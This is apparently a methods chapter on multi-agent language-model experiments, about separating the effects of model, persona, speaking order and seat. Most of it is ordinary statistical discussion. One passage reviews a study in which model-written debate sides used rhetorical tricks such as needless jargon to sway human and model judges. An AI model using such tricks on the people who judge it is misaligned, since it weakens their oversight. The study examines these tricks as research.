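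## Does the model or the persona explain more of the behaviour?

Once researchers have paired every model with every persona, they can compare how much each affects behaviour, usually by calculating the share of variance it explains. The published shares differ greatly. In one experiment, the model explained almost six times as much variance as the persona, while in another the persona explained about 300 times as much as the model. The results differ because the teams measured different behaviour and chose very different personas, not because either team miscalculated.

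### A social network with five models

Roytburg and Ippolito found the large effect of the model in a simulated social network they built. They ran it 214 times with five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, each from a different company: gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The personas came from Moltbook, a real social platform whose users are AI agents. One persona is an analyst with a passion for platform economics.

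In each run, every agent first publishes one post. Then, in each of 100 steps, each agent has a 30% chance of getting a turn. On its turn, it sees a recap of its own recent activity and a feed of 20 posts, then writes a post or a comment. The feed favours recent posts and posts with many comments, with some randomness added separately for each agent. The prompts never reveal which model an agent runs on.

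A hundred runs mixed two models among 20 agents, 90 runs mixed three models among 30 agents, and 24 runs mixed four models among 40 agents. Each run split the personas into equal groups, one per model, and the models rotated through the groups between runs. If a model's agents exceeded their share of the posts by more than five percentage points, they could only comment until the others caught up.

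### Who comments on whom

To measure whether one model's agents seek out another's posts, Roytburg and Ippolito define the excess engagement of model X with model Y:

H(X→Y) = observed share of comments / expected share of comments − 1

The observed share is the fraction of all comments that X's agents wrote on posts by Y's agents. The expected share is what random commenting would produce. With n agents in total, it is

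(agents using X / n) × (agents using Y / (n − 1))

When X and Y are the same model, the second numerator is one smaller, because an agent's comments on its own posts don't count.

Suppose a run has 10 Magistral agents and 10 gpt-oss agents that write 1,000 comments between them. If they commented at random, 10/20 × 10/19, or 26.3%, of the comments would be from Magistral agents on gpt-oss posts. If there are 342 such comments instead of the expected 263, H is 342/263 − 1, or +0.30.

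H can also be high because X's agents comment a lot on everything, so it's safest to compare H values for the same commenting model. In the three-model runs, Magistral agents had an H of +0.67 towards gpt-oss and −0.17 towards each other, a difference that can't be due to how much they comment overall.

Averaged over the two-model and three-model runs, every model commented on gpt-oss posts more than expected by chance and on Magistral posts less, including gpt-oss and Magistral on their own posts. The 23% gap mentioned earlier is the same pattern within a persona. Averaged over 73 runs, a persona's posts received 11.5 comments each when gpt-oss wrote them and 8.9 when Magistral did.

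The models seem to attract comments through what they write. Posts by gpt-oss are longer and full of audit trails and cryptographic proofs. Adjusting for length removes about half of gpt-oss's advantage in comments. Once the analysis includes both length and vocabulary, knowing which model wrote the posts adds almost nothing to the prediction.

### The two shares

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. A factor's share is the part of the variance that remains if every agent's figure is replaced by the average for its level of that factor, such as the average for its model. Roytburg and Ippolito calculated these shares for comments per post:

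| Models in the run | Model's share | Persona's share | Model, cross-validated | Persona, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

The cross-validated columns correct for the advantage that personas get from outnumbering models. There are 43 personas but only five models, and 43 averages will fit more of the random variation by chance. Cross-validation calculates the averages from four fifths of the data and uses them to predict the rest. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the overall mean every time.

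By this measure, the model and the persona explain about the same amount of the behaviour in two-model runs. In four-model runs, the persona has no visible effect. Its 5.6% share of the variance is close to the roughly 5% that 43 meaningless labels would explain by chance across the 838 observations.

Roytburg and Ippolito also trained a classifier to identify the model and persona behind a post or comment. It was right about the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would be right 20% of the time for five models and 2.3% of the time for 43 personas. The gap also depends on the classifier's input. When it received all of an agent's posts at once, converted into numbers that capture their meaning, it identified the persona 83% of the time and the model 79% of the time. With numbers that capture only style, it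 identified the persona 22% of the time and the model 76% of the time. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that an agent's style reflects its model and its topics reflect its persona.

### Does the attraction depend on the platform?

Several of the platform's rules affect the results, including its cap on posting. When Roytburg and Ippolito removed the cap in a check with a single random seed, GLM-4 agents wrote between 74% and 83% of all posts. In the three-model network that included gpt-oss, the average H towards gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52. GLM-4 received the most engagement there, so without a cap it would have looked like the most popular model. The cap makes sense for comparing how attractive the models' individual posts are.

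The feed also affects the measured attraction. With a nearly random feed, Qwen's H towards gpt-oss rose from +0.19 to +0.35. When every agent saw the same ranking with no randomness, the attraction vanished (−0.03). Roytburg and Ippolito take this as evidence that the ranking didn't create the attraction by promoting posts that were already popular, which seems right. But it also means that identical feeds could hide a real difference between models, because all the agents crowd onto the same few posts, whoever wrote them.

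The choice of outcome can change whether the model or the persona explains more. In two-model runs, the persona explains more if the outcome is the total number of comments an agent receives, because some personas post more often and so receive more comments. Dividing by the number of posts removes this effect. That is appropriate for measuring whose posts are better liked, but not for measuring who gets the most attention, because posting often is one way to get it.

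Whether the model or the persona explains more also depends on which models take part. When Roytburg and Ippolito left out the two-model runs that included GLM-4, the model's share fell to 2.3% and the persona's rose to 13.3%. Without Qwen, the model's share was 6.2% and the persona's was 12.4%.

### Why does the model's share rise?

The model's share triples between two-model and four-model runs, and Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that models may come to dominate as networks grow more mixed. But the runs also differ in which models meet. The design implies that gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least attractive models, met in 10 of the 100 two-model runs, 27 of the 90 three-model runs and all 24 four-model runs, none of which included Gemma.

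Nearly all of the 31.7% comes from one model. Just knowing whether an agent runs on gpt-oss explains 28.8%.

Roytburg and Ippolito also ran 39 four-model networks that included Gemma, but they don't report variance shares for them. The average H towards gpt-oss was between +0.68 and +0.84 in these networks, compared with +0.93 in the 24 without Gemma. The average towards Magistral was −0.19 or −0.29, compared with −0.70 without Gemma, and Gemma usually ranked last. The 31.7% therefore comes from the most lopsided of the four model combinations, and the others would probably give a smaller share.

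Gemma's absence doesn't explain the rise, though. Counting only runs without Gemma, the model's share still climbs from 8.1% to 18.9% to 31.7%.

A better explanation is that these figures count only an agent's own model. In a two-model run, an agent's comments per post also depend on which other model is present, since some models comment more than others. Roytburg and Ippolito calculated a combined share for an agent's own model and its partners. In the runs without Gemma, this share hardly changed, at 32.1% with two models, 32.2% with three and 31.7% with four. In the four-model runs, every agent had the same mix of models around it, so differences between partners could not explain any of the variation, and the whole share went to the agent's own model.

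H also exaggerates the growth because its maximum rises with the number of models. If gpt-oss received every comment, its H would be about +1 in a two-model run but about +3 in a four-model run. If a gpt-oss post always attracted 1.75 times as many comments as another model's post, its H would be 0.27 with two models, 0.40 with three and 0.47 with four. Roytburg and Ippolito observed averages of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.93. Since even the four-model runs with Gemma exceeded 0.47, some of the growth is probably real, but it is much smaller than a tripling.

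### When the persona explains 90%

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, a persona with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, or no persona. Each agent described a typical workday and then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models rated the same symptoms from the description alone. Their ratings of a sample of 20 descriptions agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

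Over 3,473 conversations, the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and the model explained 0.3%. For the observers' ratings, the figures were 89.5% and 2.6%.

These agents worked alone, so no other agent's behaviour could affect the result. The high-symptom prompt describes a person who often loses focus, forgets appointments and interrupts others, and the questionnaire covers similar symptoms. The questionnaire was therefore close to a test of whether the agents had read their prompts, and the persona is expected to explain most of the answers.

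In a second experiment, agents talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Their questionnaire answers hardly changed, but the observers' average symptom rating for the high-symptom persona fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18. It fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude. The persona's share of the observers' ratings was 80.3%, and the model's was 4.0%. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that part of the decline may come from the conversation drifting to other topics or from how the raters treat longer texts. Still, a short experiment may overstate how much a persona will matter in a long one.

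### When the story explains more than either

Sometimes the setting matters more than the persona. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) wrote three detective-style games, one about a student investigating a disease on an island, one about an engineer tracing a computer fault, and one about a detective solving a diamond theft in a mansion. All three have four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around.

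Three models played the games with ten personas, such as a "social" learner who prefers conversation and a "hands-on" learner who prefers testing. Each game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. For example, talking made up 29% of GPT-4o's actions in the disease game but only 6% in the computer game, where reading made up 58%. The exception was movement, for which Llama's persona explained slightly more of the variance than the story did.

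The agents weren't simply adapting to what worked. In the disease game, talking more was associated with less success for GPT-4o, although it was associated with slightly more success for Llama.

Wang and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they do not report what share of the behaviour the model explains. Their averages suggest that the model mattered less than the story. The three models spent 52% to 63% of their actions reading in the computer game and 21% to 27% in the disease game.

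Within a single story, however, the persona explained up to 64% of the variance, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. A team using only the computer game might have concluded that personas largely control behaviour.

### Why the shares disagree

Results differ partly because studies measure different outcomes. Answers about symptoms listed in the prompt will follow the persona, while the number of replies a post attracts depends on its style, which follows the model. In EO-Agents, too, the judge's model mattered far more for one kind of score than for another.

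Agents' descriptions of themselves also predict their behaviour poorly. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied records of agents running on 80 models across 12 kinds of task. They found six traits, such as planning ahead and talkativeness, that were stable within a model and differed between models. These traits correlated only weakly with the models' answers to personality questionnaires, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Even extraversion on the questionnaire and energetic language during tasks had a correlation of only 0.07. An experiment that uses questionnaires could therefore produce quite different estimates of how much the model and the persona each explain than one that records actions, even with the same agents.

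The other main reason is that researchers choose how far apart the levels of each factor are. In the budget committee, the choice of model raises or lowers an agent's count of aggressive acts by 1 from the average, and the choice of persona raises or lowers it by 3. Ignoring noise, the model contributes a variance of 1² = 1 and the persona contributes 3² = 9, so the model accounts for 1/10, or 10%, of the variance.

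Now suppose the team replaces the mediator and the strategist with two milder personas that move the count by only 0.5 in either direction. Their variance is 0.25, so the model's share becomes 1/1.25, or 80%, even though replacing A with B still adds 2 acts with either persona.

The ADHD experiment resembles the first case, because its personas range from almost no symptoms to severe ones. In the social network, all the personas are regular users of the same platform, and many are interested in similar technical subjects. The choice of models affects the model's share in the same way, as the runs without GLM-4 showed.

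Random variation between runs also lowers both shares. If single runs of the committee vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3, this noise adds 9 to the variance, and the shares fall from 10% and 90% to 5% and 47%. Averaging three runs before the analysis cuts the noise variance to 3 and raises the shares to 8% and 69%. Wang and colleagues averaged three trials in this way, while Roytburg and Ippolito analysed each agent in each run separately, so the two studies' percentages would differ even if the underlying effects were the same.

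Shares of variance also exaggerate the contrast between effects, because variance is calculated from squared differences. The persona's effect in the committee is three times the model's, so its share is nine times as large. Wang and colleagues report that the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona, which means the story's effect was roughly two to six times as large.

### Report the differences as well

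For these reasons, researchers should report differences in natural units (comments per post, aggressive acts, points on a scale) alongside the shares. A reader can compare 11.5 comments per post with 8.9 without knowing how varied the personas were. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages for each persona in the ADHD experiment, on the 36-point scale.

| Persona | Questionnaire, lowest | Questionnaire, highest | Observers, lowest | Observers, highest |
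|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 (DeepSeek) | 17.9 (Claude) | 0.3 (GPT OSS) | 5.1 (Gemini) |
| Low symptoms | 0.0 (Gemini) | 2.3 (Llama) | 0.0 (DeepSeek) | 2.0 (GPT OSS) |
| Moderate symptoms | 15.7 (Claude) | 22.1 (GPT OSS) | 10.0 (Claude) | 18.6 (GPT 5.1) |
| High symptoms | 25.8 (Llama) | 31.3 (Gemini) | 16.5 (Llama) | 22.3 (Gemini) |

The models can differ considerably within one condition even when the model's overall share of the variance is small. Although that share is only 0.3% for the questionnaire, Claude scored 10 points higher than DeepSeek when neither had a persona, and the published averages and spreads imply that the model accounts for about half of the variance in that condition. The model's overall share is only 2.6% for the observers' ratings, but the observers rated GPT 5.1 almost 9 points above Claude with the moderate persona. That difference would matter a great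 deal to a researcher who needs an agent with moderate symptoms.

A full table of averages also shows interaction effects. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* reports them for four small models in its environmental policy game. In some scenarios, the payoffs rewarded everyone for choosing the polluting option. When the agents had identity descriptions, groups almost never settled on that outcome, even when they could see the full payoff table. Without the descriptions but with the payoffs visible, Qwen groups settled on it in 65% to 90% of cases. Llama and Mistral groups still didn't, and Llama behaved almost identically under all conditions. One overall share for "persona" would average a very large effect on Qwen with almost none on Llama.

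### One persona, several wordings

The same persona can be worded in different ways, so a study that uses only one prompt for each persona cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the wording.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that the layout of a role description can have a large effect on behaviour. They described the same strategic player, who wants to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Two agents with the same model and layout then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. Changing the layout shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

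In this game, a team that tested only one layout could easily rank the models in an order that another layout would reverse. Repeated play probably magnifies the effect, since one defection can provoke another. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had a smaller effect, moving most cooperation rates by less than 10 points.

In the ADHD experiment, differences between the three wordings of each persona explained less than 1% of the variance. But the moderate persona's average questionnaire score was 15.1 when the prompt set the symptoms at "3 out of 7" and 21.1 when it said they "sometimes" occur. Wordings that seem equivalent may not mean quite the same thing, and a numerical scale leaves more open to interpretation.

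Wang and colleagues tested what makes a persona's effect on behaviour consistent when the story changes. They scored each persona on how similarly it made agents behave across the three games, relative to other personas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When they replaced words like "conversation and discussion" in the social learner's prompt with phrases like "collaborative epistemic exchange", the persona's score with GPT-4o fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A similar rewrite lowered a second persona's score from 0.86 to 0.37, but that persona had scored about zero with the same model in the main experiment, so the scores are shaky. Still, it's plausible that a prompt works more reliably if it names things the agent can do.

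Researchers can separate the effect of a persona from the effect of its wording by writing each persona in at least three ways and using every wording with every model. They can then compare the difference between personas with the differences among wordings of one persona. Suppose three mediator prompts produce 1, 2 and 3 aggressive acts, and three strategist prompts produce 7, 8 and 9. The gap of 6 between the averages clearly comes from the personas. If the mediator prompts had instead produced 0, 1 and 5 acts and the strategist prompts 2, 8 and 14, the averages would be the same, but different wordings could have shrunk or reversed the gap.

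### Traits that nobody assigned

Even a carefully worded persona leaves out most of a person, and the model fills in the rest from whatever else is in its context. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe how this can spoil experiments with simulated users. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man who tries one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to answer like a serious athlete. If the coach gives only general advice, the model may play someone less active. A higher satisfaction rating for the second coach could then mean that the coach is better or that the model is playing a man who is easier to please.

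Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*. It can't happen in a randomised trial with people, because a coach can't change who a participant was before they met.

To detect this drift, they borrow a method from epidemiology called a *negative control outcome*, an outcome that the treatment can't affect in reality but that would reveal a difference between the groups. For example, they ask the simulated user about race or citizenship, in a separate branch of the conversation so that the question can't influence the main result. They then add up the differences in how often each answer occurs under the two treatments and halve the total to get a distance. If 60% of the men say they played sport at school after meeting the technical coach, and 35% after meeting the other, the "yes" and "no" rates each differ by 0.25, so the distance is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. Without drift it would be close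 to zero, though rarely exactly zero in a small sample.

One study tested six models in an opinion survey and in conversations about books and films, starting from personas that gave only age and sex. Most of the models drifted. In the survey, a leading statement before the question was enough to change the mix of political and personal backgrounds that the simulated people reported.

In these experiments the treatment causes the drift, while the persona prompt stays the same. But when researchers compare personas, the prompt is the treatment, and it may well change traits they didn't intend to change too. A model given the role "strategist" might play an older, richer or more senior person than one given "mediator". Two models might also play different people from the same prompt. The difference between the models would be real, but it might disappear if the prompt specified more.

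Other agents can react to these extra traits. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, paired an agent that had a gender or racial persona with an agent that had none, and counted how often the second agent switched to the first agent's answer. They kept the opening answers the same and changed only the persona. Across three models from 2024 and 2025, the gap between the most and least persuasive persona averaged 6.7 percentage points. With gender personas on science problems, the gap was 10.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 1.3 for GPT-4o. Some gap would appear by chance, so the smallest ones are weak evidence that personas matter. But if every mediator in a study has a woman's name and every strategist a man's, part of the apparent effect of mediating could come from the names.

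On the budget committee, the team could copy each conversation at the end of a run and ask the agent in the copy about its age, country and education. If mediators and strategists give different answers although neither prompt mentions these things, the prompts have changed more than the team intended. Adding the missing details to both prompts may help, but Lin and colleagues found that it can also make this drift worse. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift for several models, while adding religion and then answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The extra details made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film conversations. Because the effect varies, the team should repeat the check after every change to the prompts.

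## How much does the seat matter?

An agent's seat has several parts:

- *speaking order*: what the conversation already contains when the agent writes
- *reading position*: where the agent's message appears in the text that another agent reads
- *information*: facts in one agent's prompt that the others' prompts lack, such as the chair's cost figures
- *authority*: what the software lets the agent do, such as choosing which proposal goes to a vote
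- *payoffs*: what the agent stands to gain

The parts of a seat affect the model in different ways. Authority takes effect after the model has written something, when the software counts a vote or carries out a command. It changes what the model writes only if a prompt mentions it or includes its results. Payoffs are usually a few lines in the prompt and may have little effect on what a model writes, as with Llama in the environmental policy game. Of the five parts, speaking order has the best evidence.

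### How an early answer spreads

When agents take turns discussing a question, the first agent receives only the question, so its first answer is the only message written independently of the others. The second agent also receives the first answer, and the third receives both earlier answers. If the first two agree, the third has read the same answer twice, with reasons, before it answers. In the second round, the first agent rereads its own answer along with two that it may have influenced.

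*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) gives an example in which three agents discuss what determines the dimensions engineers choose for a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. When each model answers alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly picks the diameter of the shaft, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picks the thickness of the key. In the discussion, two Flash-Lite agents speak first and both pick thickness. Gemini 2.5 Flash then agrees with them without ever mentioning the shaft, and all three agents keep the wrong answer to the end.

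Reading position can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents first formed their views independently, then read those views before updating their answers. The researchers varied the order of the views in the text, and later ones had more influence. An agent can therefore benefit from speaking first and from being read last. In ordinary turn-taking, speaking order also determines reading order, because the latest message is nearest the end of the text the next agent reads. The budget committee could separate the two effects by having all members write their opening statements privately, then showing the statements to each member in a random order.

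### One stronger agent and two weaker ones

Xu and colleagues measured how much speaking order matters in teams of three. One agent used a stronger model, and the other two used the same weaker model. They spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer. The stronger agent spoke first in one order and last in the other. The researchers tried both orders with ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four sets. When answering alone, the stronger models were right 62.3% of the time on average and the weaker ones 41.3%.

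To find out which side prevailed, the researchers compared the team's final answer with the answers that the two models gave alone. They counted only questions on which the models disagreed when alone and the team ended up with one of those two answers:

influence of the stronger agent = questions that ended with its answer / all questions counted

Suppose the two models disagree on 100 questions. The team's final answer matches the stronger model's on 48, the weaker model's on 42, and neither on 10. The stronger agent's influence is then 48/90, or 53%. About 45% of the questions in the experiment met both conditions.

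The stronger agent's influence averaged 58.8% when it spoke last and 79.8% when it spoke first, a difference of 21 percentage points. Its influence was higher when it spoke first for all ten pairs on all four question sets, though sometimes only barely.

The stronger agent was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, each paired with the same five weaker models. The figures for the separate pairs therefore also give a crossed comparison of two models and two seats:

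| Stronger agent's model | Influence when last | Influence when first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 87% |

Moving to first place added 25 points for the older model and 17 for the newer one. Replacing the older model with the newer one added 21 points in last place and 14 in first. So the seat mattered slightly more than the model, even though Gemini 3 Flash was far more accurate alone (72% vs. 53%). A study that always put the older model first and the newer one last would have found the older one slightly more influential.

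Accuracy changed much less. Teams were right 68.8% of the time with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last, a difference of 2.3 points. Even in the worse order, teams were more accurate than the stronger model working alone.

The loss was probably small because the stronger agent gave way more readily when it was wrong. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions changes which side wins on about 9 questions in 100. If the stronger agent had given way on a random selection of disagreements, the team would have lost about 4 correct answers per 100, but it lost only 2.3.

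Order mattered more when the models were closer in ability. At the average gap of 21 points in solo accuracy, speaking first increased a model's influence by 21 points, and each additional point of gap reduced that advantage by about 0.4 points (p = 0.019). For two models 8 points apart, the same trend gives an advantage of about 26 points. The effect is therefore probably larger than average in comparisons of leading models, which often have similar abilities. The effect of order on accuracy showed no such trend (p = 0.50).

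### Why two copies of the weaker model?

Xu and colleagues used two copies of the same weaker model so that the weaker side would act as a single unit. With two different weaker models, they would also have had to vary which one spoke first and which one the stronger agent followed. That would have multiplied the number of conditions and made the effect of the stronger agent's place harder to isolate.

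But two copies of one model are likely to agree, so a stronger agent that speaks last usually faces two agents that already agree with each other. Some of the 21 points may come from being outnumbered rather than from speaking late. Putting the stronger agent in the middle would help show how much, but the experiment didn't test that order.

The weaker model also holds two of the three votes in every run, so the stronger agent can't win a disagreement unless at least one weaker agent changes its answer. The stronger agent's influence figures therefore reflect both how persuasive it is and how readily the weaker model changes its answer. They don't measure how often the stronger agent would prevail against a single opponent.

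### When does order stop mattering?

The advantage of speaking first varied a great deal between question sets:

| Question set | Influence when last | Influence when first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 73% | 81% | 8 |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning in many subjects) | 63% | 82% | 19 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 54% | 75% | 21 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) | 45% | 81% | 36 |

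An agent that speaks last can check an algebra answer by working through the problem, but it can't check an obscure fact about metal keys that way, so two confident agents may well change its answer. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the largest and smallest seat effects. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with two Flash-Lite agents on SuperGPQA, its influence was 22% in last place and 80% in first. When it worked with two Mistral Small agents on the algebra problems, its influence was 61% in last place and 62% in first.

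Speaking order can also have an early effect that fades as the discussion continues. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate political questions for ten rounds, with opening and closing statements. Another model scored how strongly each agent agreed with a position, from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six speaking orders and found that average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence differed significantly between them. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

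The results may differ from those of the multiple-choice experiment partly because the partisan agents' personas kept reminding them what to believe. The agents answering exam questions had no assigned position to return to once they gave up their own answer.

For their main study, Bandaru and colleagues fixed the order as neutral, Republican, Democrat, so that no partisan would set the tone. This gives every model the same conditions within a given seat, but the Democrat always speaks last in a round. That might help explain one of the main findings, that Republican agents drift towards the Democrats. The test of all six orders makes it less likely that the seat caused this drift. Repeating the main comparison with the two partisans swapped would be a more direct check.

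### One outcome changes, another doesn't

In Zou, Yao and colleagues' *CalBench* (2026), speaking order affected one outcome and had no detectable effect on another. Five agents each manage a private calendar and must schedule a series of meetings, each involving three of them. An agent may have to move errands or earlier meetings to make room, which has a cost. The researchers measured how far the total cost exceeded that of the best possible schedule, and how much of each calendar the other agents learned. For the second measure, they asked every agent after each meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth.

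The first speaker in a meeting revealed about 4.7 calendar slots' worth of information beyond a fixed allowance, compared with 3.8 for later speakers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is between each agent's meetings as first speaker and its other meetings in the same game, so the model, calendar and neighbours are the same. Excess cost hardly differed (1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for later ones).

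This makes sense given how the agents reach a decision. The first speaker has to propose or rule out times before it knows how much the others will say, and it can't take back what it has revealed. The group can still improve its choice of meeting time until everyone has agreed.

Differences between models were larger than the effect of speaking first. In games where every errand cost the same to move, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed 13.7 slots per game and GPT-5.4 Mini revealed 5.4. An agent that spoke first in all three of its meetings would reveal about 2.8 more slots than one that never did. The tasks balanced who spoke first, but the second and third speaking positions were tied to particular seats, so Zou and colleagues combined those two positions in their analysis.

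The private calendars also show that information matters only if a model uses it. In games where some errands cost more to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It also had the highest excess cost, at 1.49, compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the others. It may have mentioned its costs less often partly because the prompt told agents not to share their cost figures and to describe difficulty only in general terms, so a model that followed the prompt less closely would look more cooperative here.

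### The first side that a judge hears

Judges hold a different kind of seat because they read the discussion without joining it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One model-written side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon. In the debates without tricks, judges were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Across all the debates, the figures were 63% and 41%.

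The evidence for this apparently huge effect comes from just four stories, each of which appeared in only one order. The correct side spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy was 72% and 66% for these two stories, compared with 51% and 29% for the other two.

The first two stories may have seemed easier because the correct side spoke first, or they may really have been easier, in which case speaking order may have had little to do with the result. If the researchers had picked at random which two stories the correct side would open, they would have picked the two easiest one time in six. Speaking order is still confounded with story, although the researchers describe the order as balanced and free of confounding. The balance only ensures that the correct side speaks first in half the stories.

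The 75% and 32% also come from only 32 and 40 judges, respectively. Running four more debates, each with one of the same stories in the reverse order, would give much better evidence than adding several hundred judges to the existing debates.

### A persona can offset a seat

Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the influence that the stronger agent lost by speaking last. They gave it a persona low in agreeableness and told it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. Its influence rose from 58.8% to 68.4%, an increase nearly half as large as it would have gained by speaking first, and the team's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. In the example about metal keys, the less agreeable agent insisted on the diameter of the shaft, and both weaker agents changed their answers in the next round.

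A highly agreeable persona had the opposite effect, reducing influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1. A study that always gave the last seat to a stubborn character could therefore miss much of the seat's effect, while giving the seat to an agreeable character would exaggerate that effect.

Giving the stronger agent more influence didn't always help the team. When the researchers also made both weaker agents highly agreeable, the stronger agent's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker agents were sometimes right, and once made highly agreeable, they may have deferred too easily.

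Much of the persona's effect seems to come from the explicit instructions. When one pair of models got a shorter prompt that only named the trait, the stronger agent's influence differed by about 4 points between low and high agreeableness. With the full prompt, the difference for the same pair was 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond.

The stronger agent spoke last in all these personality tests, so they can't show whether stubbornness would help a first speaker as much. A persona's effect might also depend on the seat's authority, with a domineering persona making little difference in an ordinary committee member but a large one in a chair who controls the vote. To find out, experimenters would have to test each model with every persona in every seat.

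### Does a learned role belong to the agent or to its place?

The effect of speaking order can also be mistaken for something an agent has learned. ExRole, whose factorial experiment appeared earlier, groups similar patterns of behaviour from records of past teamwork. It turns each group into a written role, such as researcher or verifier, and assigns that role to an agent with a fixed number and a fixed turn. An agent may search a lot because it is the researcher, or just because it speaks early, when the team has found nothing yet.

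Liu and colleagues combined three speaking orders with three ways of assigning the roles to the agents, without further training. Whichever agent had the researcher role did the heavy searching. They also found that the mix of searches and answers differed 48 to 60 times as much between two roles as between two agents playing the same role, on a scale where identical mixes score zero.

The written instruction moves with the role, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this behaviour comes from training and how much from the instruction. It does show that the role is more than an agent's number or turn.

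Order still affected how well the team did. Scores were lowest with the order analyst, verifier, researcher, which leaves the main searcher until last.

### Seats that researchers can't rotate

Some seats differ too much from the rest for agents to usefully trade places. Suppose a game has one referee, who can see every player's cards and impose penalties, and three players, who can do neither. Moving the referee agent to a player's seat changes nearly everything about its situation, so any difference in its behaviour there is weak evidence about the model.

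Researchers can still compare models by putting each one in the referee's seat. If model A imposes 12 penalties per game and model B imposes 7, with the same players and the same instructions, then A is the stricter referee in this game. This doesn't show that A is stricter than the models playing the game, because they have never had the power to penalise anyone.

The comparison is most precise when the seat comes last, as in EO-Agents, because every model can then judge exactly the same material. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues also had six language models judge all their debates, but they used the judgments to select the material, keeping a manipulated debate only if the trick moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none the other way. Their collection is therefore unsuitable for estimating how often such tricks work on models.

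A referee's intervention changes the rest of the game, so each model has to make its decision from the same saved point, as with the copied bargaining conversations. Researchers can also vary the seat's features separately, as with the committee's chair, by hiding the players' cards from the referee while leaving it the power to penalise.

Sometimes only one model can hold the referee's seat, perhaps because no other can process the full record of the game. Researchers then can't separate the model's effect from the seat's, so they have no basis for ranking the model against the players. They can still report how the game goes with that model as referee and test whether its decisions change with its persona prompt, its powers or the players it faces.

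## What else changes when the model changes?

Rotation separates a model's effect from the effects of its persona and seat, but other things can still change along with the model. If model B replaces model A as referee, the players may see a different name, and the new referee may run at a different temperature or make more errors. If a third language model grades the referee's conduct, it may give B higher scores just because of B's style. The measured difference between A and B includes any such effects unless the researchers separate them out.

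### Names in the chat

An identity label is what agents are told, truly or falsely, about which model they or other agents are. The prompts in Emergence World, for example, named each agent's model. Models don't treat these names neutrally. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), researchers asked models which AI assistant they would recommend. Claude came up in 92% of the answers from Anthropic's models, but in only 15% of those from other companies' models.

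In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) tested how names affect a group. Seven open models planned a project together in a chat, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. All seven ran on one company's servers, which kept speed and message format the same. Each agent's prompt contained only its name and a list of the other agents. The study covers 208 runs under 12 conditions.

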